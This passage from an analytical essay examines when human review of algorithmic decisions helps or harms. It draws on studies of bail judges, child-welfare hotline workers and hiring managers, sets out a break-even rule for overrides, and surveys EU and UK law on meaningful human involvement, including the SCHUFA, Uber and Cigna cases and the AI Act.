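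To check whether those managers had faced a weak set of green applicants, the researchers looked at people whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The managers also didn't seem to be trading length of stay for productivity, since the available figures showed no sign that exceptions raised hourly output.

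Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The pattern persisted when they looked only at applicant groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error was less likely. They also caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or team work than in jobs where each person works alone on one repeated task.

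*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides stronger evidence, from 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in one large city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of a points-based tool's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. A lenient judge may see more misconduct among the people she releases just because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been had the tool released the 80 it scored as safest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the estimate relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

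About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and around 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points. The judges detained about one defendant in six, and the misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9 per cent. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been slightly lower, at 14.7 per cent, if the court had released everyone.

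These results support the second premise but don't settle what a court should do, because the other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so a limit on the number of overrides would restrict good and bad judges alike. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. Of the characteristics the researchers tested, only a career in law enforcement predicted poor performance.

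The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore measures how well judges second-guess a score using a written report. Judges who question the defendant might do better or worse.

### What people know that the tool doesn't

Meehl himself allowed an exception. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The arrears note on the warehouse worker's payroll record was a fact of this kind, since it explained the £300 and the tool hadn't used it. But people who are free to look for such exceptions may find them too often.

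Angelova and colleagues found signs of both. The better and worse judges used the facts available to the tool in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges were also too suspicious of defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants unconnected to that case.

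People may also notice when a tool is using wrong data. The Allegheny County hotline is a rare test of this because its tool malfunctioned in real use. When someone reported possible abuse or neglect, the tool showed the call worker a risk score from 1 to 20, and the worker decided whether to send an investigator. The tool added a "mandatory" label for the highest-risk families. A fault in the database queries wrongly entered some facts about families as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

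When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the true score was higher and in about 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right to investigate more often when the tool had understated the risk, since more than half of the investigated families in those cases went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

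Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent an investigator in 66 per cent of all cases labelled "mandatory" and in 57 per cent of those where the label was a mistake. Below the top of the scale, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores. Some of the investigations that followed inflated scores were probably justified, since a family may need a visit whatever its score. But a worker who fears missing an abused child also has good reason not to override a score that seems too high.

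De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could correct the tool because they heard the call and could open the family's original records, which still contained the facts the tool had lost. They also point to the workers' experience doing the job before the tool arrived. A worker who had never made these decisions without a score might not know what to look for. A deployer that removed the original records to simplify the screen would make the correction impossible.

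Cheng and colleagues studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They calculated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families it sent for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The smaller gap is evidence against the idea that human discretion always adds prejudice to a neutral score, though it doesn't prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

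Another reason for discretion is that a person who may lose her liberty or her income can reasonably expect somebody to consider her own circumstances, even if a formula that ignored them would be right slightly more often. But she also has just as strong an interest in being treated like everyone else in her position, and an official who tries to consider her circumstances may instead be influenced by something irrelevant, such as her accent.

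Sentencing in Virginia shows both a benefit and a drawback of discretion. Judges received a risk score and a recommendation on whether to spare low-risk offenders prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed whom judges sent to prison but led to no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In their simulations, strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people.

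A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the risk score suggests may have understood the risk. Young people reoffend more often, but many people also consider them less to blame, and a judge may take blame into account in sentencing. Her override may therefore be just, even though it is a mistake if judged only as a prediction of reoffending. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Virginia judges' departures from the recommendations also led to longer sentences for Black offenders. A rule that gives judges discretion in order to protect young offenders would also have to address those longer sentences.

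### Recommendations as cover

The argument so far has assumed that people follow a recommendation because they believe it, but they may also follow it because it protects them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's (2022) formal model, the recommendation acts as a default and the decision-maker faces a penalty for departing from it. For example, a doctor whose patient dies may fear the consequences more if they ignored recommended procedure than if they followed it.

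This effect is usually hard to separate from that of the information in the score, because the two arrive together. Albright found an exception in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same, so if recommendations mattered only for the information they carry, the judges' decisions shouldn't have changed.

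Release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored, so not all of the rise was due to the recommendation. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants just below the high-risk line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious without a score.

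Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed when someone they release commits a crime, and a recommendation lets them share the blame with whoever wrote it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation was part of a statute, so some judges may have followed it out of duty, reading it as an instruction from the legislature about how lenient to be.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges are unlikely to have gained and lost trust in the tool so quickly.

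A recommendation can be useful because it protects the person who follows it from some of the blame. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and a judge who already thought a defendant safe to release may have needed only a way to share the blame. But a wrong recommendation gives the same protection. If a deployer investigates every override that ends badly and never investigates an acceptance, staff may accept recommendations to avoid blame, so the deployer can't treat a low override rate as a sign that they agree with the tool.

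### The break-even rule

Whether overrides help on balance depends on the tool as well as on the person. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overturns. If everyone simply follows the tool, the share of wrong decisions is *w*. With a reviewer, it is

*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*f*.

The first part is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Review reduces the total only if she corrects more than she adds, so that *wc* > (1 − *w*)*f*. Rearranged, this is

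*c* ÷ *f* > (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*.

The left side measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the right side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one. In the benefits office, that number depends on which claims she reviews:

| Claims reviewed | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | *c* ÷ *f* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,020 | 8,980 | 8.8 |
| 1,140 flagged | 980 | 160 | 0.16 |
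| 8,860 not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 220 |

To reduce errors, an officer who reviewed every claim would have to be almost nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. Most of the claims she reviewed would be unflagged, and nearly all of those outputs are correct, so even a low rate of needless changes would create more errors than the few overpayments she found. Among the flagged claims, six in seven outputs are wrong, so she could reduce errors even by overriding at random. Random overriding is equally likely to change a wrong output and a right one, and this ratio of 1 is enough whenever more than half of the outputs are wrong.

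By this count she would do better still to dismiss every flag, cutting the errors from 980 to 160, although the office would then recover nothing. The count is misleading because it treats a missed overpayment and a false accusation as equally bad. When the costs differ, the condition becomes

*c* ÷ *f* > [(1 − *w*) ÷ *w*] × [cost of overturning a right output ÷ cost of leaving a wrong one].

Suppose the office would otherwise send a repayment demand for every flag, and considers a wrongful demand nine times as bad as a missed overpayment. The ratio the officer needs falls from 0.16 to about 0.02, so almost any human check is better than none. If a flag instead leads only to a request for payslips, and a needless request is a tenth as bad as a missed overpayment, the ratio rises to 1.6. An officer who glances at each flag and dismisses the ones that look harmless may not reach that ratio.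 The office might then do better to send every request automatically and have her spend her time on the replies.

### As the tool improves

A better tool makes the reviewer's job harder. Take someone who corrects 60 per cent of wrong outputs and overturns only 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 12:

| Wrong outputs per 100 | *c* ÷ *f* must exceed | Errors per 100 after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 12.0 |
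| 10 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 19 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 99 | 5.4 |

The reviewer helps when the tool is wrong one time in five. Once the tool is wrong less than about one time in thirteen, she adds more errors than she removes, even though her skill has not changed.

Her behaviour would probably change as she came to trust the tool. She might overturn fewer right outputs, but she might also check less and correct fewer wrong ones. The errors that remain in a good tool may also be the hardest to see. Whether her review helps also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving a wrong output in place is 20 times as bad as overturning a right one, the ratio she needs with the best tool in the table falls from 99 to about 5, and her review is worthwhile again.

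Choudhury and colleagues tested nurses and physicians whose ratio was about 3, which was high enough in an experiment where about half the recommendations were wrong. If these clinicians responded the same way to a tool that was wrong one time in ten, errors would rise from 10 to about 20 per 100 cases, even assuming that every wrong recommendation they rejected led to the right decision.

The rule helps explain a pattern in 106 experiments on people working with AI, whose results Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes this finding and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the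 AI alone.

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used both reviews in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay to argue that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors assisted by AI, at least for some tasks. Medical Economics discloses that two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. Their argument is sound for tasks where the AI clearly outperforms the reviewer and the reviewer has only the same file. It is weaker on a ward, where the doctor can examine the patient, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. An average over many kinds of error is also a poor guide to the rare, disastrous errors that a hospital most wants someone to catch.

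In the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court, Imai and colleagues (2023) gave judges the Public Safety Assessment in some of 1,891 cases and withheld it in the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but that the rates of wrongful leniency and wrongful harshness were about the same with or without it.

One possible reason is that the judges lost a benefit by overriding good recommendations. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this tool made more errors than judges working alone, so there may have been little benefit to lose, and the overrides may have prevented harm. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing *c* and *f*, and we can't work those out from the judges' overall rate of agreement. Agreement may also decline. In an earlier version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that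 Virginia's judges appeared to use the risk scores less over time.

### Rationing overrides

A deployer could allow a limited number of overrides. Pokharel and colleagues worked out how best to use them. In their model, a caseworker has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of days. Each day she sees how much good an override would do and decides whether to use one. Her best policy is to override only when today's gain is larger than the value of having one more override for the remaining days.

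Suppose she has two days and one override. On half of all days the default is right and an override gains nothing. On the other days the gain averages £100, so an override saved for tomorrow is worth £50 on average. If the gains all lie between £80 and £120, she should use the override at the first opportunity. If nine gains in ten are £20 and the tenth is £820, the average is still £100, but she should pass up a £20 gain today in the hope of a larger one tomorrow. How patient she should be depends on how unequal the gains are, and multiplying them all by a thousand would not change her decision.

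The researchers compared this with records of homelessness placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used no scoring tool, so the researchers inferred a default rule from their usual decisions and counted departures from it. When places in transitional housing had recently become available, caseworkers were less likely to depart from the rule by sending a household to a basic shelter. They also departed from the rule more on Mondays than later in the week. Both patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their discretion, but the Monday pattern could just as easily come from harder cases that had waited over the weekend. The study doesn't show whether the departures helped anyone.

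Limiting overrides improves a reviewer's ratio only if she is more often right when she is more confident. With the tool that is wrong five times in 100, the reviewer in the table makes about eight overrides, three corrections and five mistakes. If she could make only three overrides and chose the three corrections, errors would fall from five to two. If her confidence were unrelated to whether she was right, the limit would reduce her corrections and mistakes in the same proportion. Her ratio would still be 12, and the tool would still do better without her.

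The same limit would do serious harm where most outputs are wrong. Of the 40 flags on the benefits officer's screen each day, about 34 are false alarms. If a manager limited her to ten overrides a day, she would have to accept at least 24 flags that she ought to dismiss.

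## When the law counts human involvement as meaningful

An officer who has used her ten daily overrides must still sign the remaining repayment demands, although she can no longer change them. A claimant who receives one of these demands could argue that the tool alone made the decision because no person was meaningfully involved. This matters in the EU and the UK, where people have extra legal protection against solely automated decisions, most of which no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved.

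### What depends on the answer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application has a similarly significant one. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let her ask for a human to step in, give her own account and contest the result.

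She can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

Once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the claimant keeps her rights to see and correct her data but may lose the right to an explanation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that the GDPR gives that right only for solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) objects that the text also allows a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority had adopted in 2020, and argues that people need an explanation just as much when an algorithm plays a crucial part in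 a human's decision. That seems right, since a claimant who has to repay £300 needs to know where the figure came from whether or not an officer signed the letter. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly fills the gap through Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions, including those made by a person.

An organisation can therefore escape several duties by putting a person at the end of the process. European regulators anticipated this in 2017 and wrote that a token review doesn't count. In March 2026 the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported on more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, many of these employers called their tools decision support, but the ICO found that often nobody was meaningfully involved.

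That finding casts doubt on the official figures, in which only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses what the new guidance would cost and achieve, notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" and infers that those systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest that the label is poor evidence of human involvement.

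### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The bureau argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no one to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the bureau would not count as having made a decision.

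The ruling focuses on how far the score determined the refusal rather than who signed it, but leaves unclear how much influence counts as "strongly". In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Most tools have less influence than that, and an organisation can't measure a tool's influence from agreement rates alone.

The admissions experiment, in which officers saw one of two equally good scores at random, offers a better method. A bank could run the same test with two versions of its credit score. If applicants nearly always got the loan when staff saw the higher of their two scores, and nearly always didn't when staff saw the lower, the bank could hardly claim that its staff were making the decisions.

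### The British criteria

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

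The main change is that British organisations may now automate most significant decisions as long as they provide the safeguards. Under the EU rule, an organisation that can't rely on a contract, a law or consent must involve a person in such decisions or stop making them. A British benefits office has less freedom than a British lender because many benefit claims contain medical information.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, lists the conditions for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision while she can still affect the outcome. She needs the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. The ICO expects all of this in every case, along with a record of how she was involved. Only designing the system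 or only entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's example of adequate involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data before warning him about lateness. The ICO doesn't say how long the review should take or how often a manager would have to decide against a warning. It sets conditions for involvement, and a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most errors. The participants in the heart-sound experiment probably met these conditions, since they heard each recording themselves and could reject any output, but they still accepted many wrong ones.

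The draft doesn't appear to be final yet. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which the Commission published on 13 November, still lists the Commission's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

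The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on the same subject. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected the code by the end of the year, but Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator was still collecting evidence for it in the autumn. Articles 22A to 22D apply in the meantime, so organisations have to work with the statute and a draft that may change.

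### Signing without reading

The criteria are easiest to understand when one of them is missing, so the table applies three of them to people who might count as the human in the loop.

| Reviewer | Acts before the decision takes effect | Can change it | Considers the relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signs denials in about a second each | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer who spot-checks, in the cases she skips | No | No | No |
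| Officer who sees only the flag | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer who has run out of overrides | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Bank employee who looks only if a customer complains | No | Yes | Perhaps |

The doctor in the first row comes from a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation. It reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to find claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

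Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software only matches codes and doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay can still end up with the bill.

The GDPR doesn't govern American insurance claims, but Cigna's practice is a useful test of the British criteria. No doctor can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so the signature adds no meaningful review. But Cigna's reply raises another difficulty, because the ICO's draft excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's payment system that rejects certain cards. If matching codes is just applying such a rule, the software made no decision of its own, and the British safeguards might not apply. A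 regulator could answer that medical necessity requires a judgment about the particular patient, which no one can write into a list of codes in advance. That is the better view where the insurer has promised that a doctor will make the judgment.

The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because no person is involved in the unchecked decisions. Suppose the benefits office sends a repayment demand for each of its 1,140 flags, and an officer examines one in twenty demands before they go out. She examines 57. The other 1,083 go out unread, and about 931 of those are unjustified.

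The office could instead admit that the unchecked demands are automated and provide the safeguards, if the rules on medical data allow it. That might be better for claimants than having an officer sign each letter after 30 seconds with the file, because they would know that a computer made the decision and that they could ask an officer to look at it. This only works if people use their rights. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

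An officer with full authority but no access to the evidence is a harder case, because she looks like a real decision-maker. She can dismiss any flag with one click, but her screen shows only "possible undeclared earnings", so she can only trust the tool or guess. The ICO's wording may not go far enough here, since it refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". An officer could look at everything the tool used and still not see the payroll note about February's arrears, which the tool didn't use. British public bodies have a separate duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide, which could require her to look further.

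Reviewers also need authority, because access to evidence doesn't help without it. When the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was used. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, but a deployer that followed it would have to prove that its reviewers influence decisions.

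### The Uber drivers

The Amsterdam court had to decide whether Uber had proved this. Four drivers had sued the company after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, Uber argued that software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. It said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's information.

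The court found that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated means, even though its arrangement was better on paper than Cigna's, with two reviewers and an instruction to look beyond the output. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the team worked in Kraków, and Uber failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

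The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. He did not dispute the interview, and the court accepted that a person had probably intervened. The interview gave him a chance to explain himself, which the other drivers didn't have, but he still lost his account. Because a person had been involved, he also lost his claim to an explanation of the algorithm.

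The ruling puts the burden of proof on Uber, which may matter more than any definition of "meaningful". Because a protocol only describes what staff should do, a deployer needs records of what the reviewer opened, whom she called and why she agreed. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on the company in October 2023 for not complying with the ruling.

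In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that software had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. France's regulator, CNIL, which had received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers, wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention".

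Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to challenge a suspension (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but whether a person made the decisions depends partly on when the reviews took place. If Uber's staff reviewed a suspension only after the driver complained, the driver had already lost income by then. Uber has appealed, and according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, no court has given a final decision.

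The Dutch authority has gone further than the ICO in one respect. PPC Land reports that the authority's 2025 draft on human intervention requires assessors to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use that power when a case warrants it. A reviewer who never overrules a tool that is often wrong would fail that test, even if her job description lets her overrule it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would make clear that a company can automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

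### Oversight under the AI Act

Data protection law relaxes its rules if a person took part in the decision, but the AI Act's oversight duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. These duties cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A French benefits office with a machine-learning version of the overpayment tool would have to comply. A version that only applied rules written by people probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act.

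Article 14 mainly governs how the developer builds the system. The design must let the people overseeing the system understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

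Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This would help claimants who currently receive a letter that gives no indication a tool was involved.

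These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety certification. Until then, a European claimant has to rely mostly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

The Act comes closer than the GDPR to addressing the problems that experiments have found, but it doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors. Its emphasis on awareness is also optimistic, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

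### Whether requiring oversight does harm

All of these rules assume that a suitably placed person can oversee the tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that rely on this assumption and concluded that they may do more harm than good. His argument has one factual premise about people and two premises about institutions.

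He starts from the claim that people can't do what the policies require. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they override a tool, they often do so in the wrong cases. If that is true, a policy that depends on human oversight doesn't protect anyone from a bad tool.

He then argues that such a policy makes things worse, because it helps the tool gain acceptance. An agency that had to defend a biased or inaccurate tool on its merits might have to abandon it. But if the agency can answer that an official always makes the final decision, the debate about the tool itself never takes place, and the result is what Green calls a false sense of security.

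Finally, he argues that oversight shifts the blame to the official who signs the decision. The agency chose the tool and the vendor built it, but when the decision turns out to be wrong, both can blame her, even though she had little chance of noticing the error.

Green's argument works if legislators can't assume that oversight will succeed in a particular office, and the evidence supports that. The factual premise is too strong if it means that people can never oversee a tool, because the intensive-care doctors and the Allegheny County hotline workers both caught many of their tools' errors, but his argument doesn't depend on that reading.

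The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test. The Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that it allocated applications and didn't decide them, and the employers described their recruitment software as decision support. Both examples fit the claim, but neither shows that the organisation would have given up the tool if it hadn't been able to point to a human. Some would have automated the decision completely, especially in the UK, where the law now makes that easier. As for blame, Uber did rely on its risk team to argue that people had made the decisions. It lost, so a court can reject this defence, at least when the drivers have a union or a lawyer to bring the case.

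Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it. The benefits office would have to test officers before launch on files with known errors, using the real screen and daily quota. If they caught only a fifth of the false flags, the office would have to change the arrangement or do without the tool. Under current rules, it could launch the tool anyway and count the same officers as a safeguard.

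Article 27 of the AI Act partly matches Green's proposal. It requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their human oversight. It doesn't require them to show that the oversight works, which is the part of Green's proposal that would have the largest effect.

Defenders of individual review have replied that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), identify nine roles a human might play, including justifying a decision to the person affected, treating that person with dignity, and slowing a process down. A reviewer who rarely catches mistakes could still be good at some of these. But Crootof and colleagues warn that combining people and machines can produce a system with the weaknesses of both. They want lawmakers to decide which role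 the reviewer is meant to play and provide what she needs to perform it.

Reuben Binns defends human judgment on grounds of individual justice. A tool treats a claimant like others who share her recorded features. Someone has to be able to ask whether her case differs in a way that matters, and testing the tool on thousands of past claims cannot answer that. On this view, following Green's proposal can show that a tool and its reviewers perform well on average but still leave a particular claimant without individual consideration.

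These replies justify having a person read the file and listen to the claimant, but not review by the doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim, who can't explain a denial, treat the patient with dignity or notice what is unusual about her. They also aren't reasons against testing oversight first, since an office can do that and still give every claimant a hearing. But testing and hearings compete for money and time. An agency with a fixed budget may have to choose between a careful trial before launch and enough officers to hear people afterwards, and for a small council the trial could cost more than the tool.

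## What can be learned by reviewing decisions afterwards

A council that can't afford to test its reviewers before launch can still examine their decisions later. This comes too late to prevent the first mistakes, but it can correct some of them and show how the tool and the staff perform on real cases. The findings depend largely on which cases someone chooses to examine.

### Four kinds of review

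Suppose the benefits officer overlooks the payroll note about February's arrears and orders the warehouse worker to repay £300. The worker can appeal, and she may bring evidence that neither the tool nor the officer had, such as a letter from her employer. Her appeal can therefore expose an error that nobody could have found in the file. But appeals reveal only the errors that people know about and have the time and confidence to contest. Nobody appeals against being overpaid, so appeals will never reveal the 40 overpaid claims that the tool missed.

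The success rate of appeals is also a poor guide to the error rate. If the office sends 200 demands, ten people appeal and six of them win, the office has learned of six wrong demands. The 190 people who didn't appeal may have agreed that they owed the money, or they may have given up.

An appeal can also correct a decision without anyone learning about the tool. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's public description of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants use the standard appeals process whether or not the model selected their case. The department can't learn from successful appeals which of the model's referrals were mistaken unless it links the two.

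To review a single case, a colleague or supervisor rereads the file. She would probably find the arrears note, which is in the file, but not evidence that was never added to it. She also can't tell from one file whether the officer makes the same mistake on others. And she knows what the officer decided, which may influence her own view.

An aggregate audit compares many decisions at once. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, covers a year of requests. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 to an official as those aged 35 to 44, but officials were 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's referred requests. An official handling one request at a time could hardly have noticed this pattern. DWP decided to retrain the model. The audit can't show whether an official was right to refuse a particular 60-year-old,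 and it can compare only groups identified in the data. For example, DWP couldn't check for disparities by race because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

An incident investigation starts from a known harm and works backwards. Investigators might find that the £300 demand went out because a payroll file arrived late and the officer's screen didn't show the update. That explains one failure well but doesn't show how common such failures are, and counting incidents doesn't show this either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated driving. Cars that drive more miles have more chances to crash, and several reports may describe the same crash. Likewise, if complaints to the benefits office double between March and June, the tool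 may have got worse, or the office may have sent twice as many letters.

### Outcomes nobody observes

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so its records can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This is selective observation, which researchers usually call the problem of selective labels. Because of it, Angelova and colleagues could only estimate how bail judges compared with their tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending models on approved applicants misstates the models' accuracy for all applicants.

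Officers in the benefits office investigate the 1,140 flagged claims and find 160 overpayments. They don't open the 8,860 unflagged claims. The office's records therefore include only flagged overpayments, and calculating the tool's sensitivity from them would give 100 per cent. The true figure is 80 per cent, because the tool missed another 40 overpayments. The records would be the same if it had missed 400.

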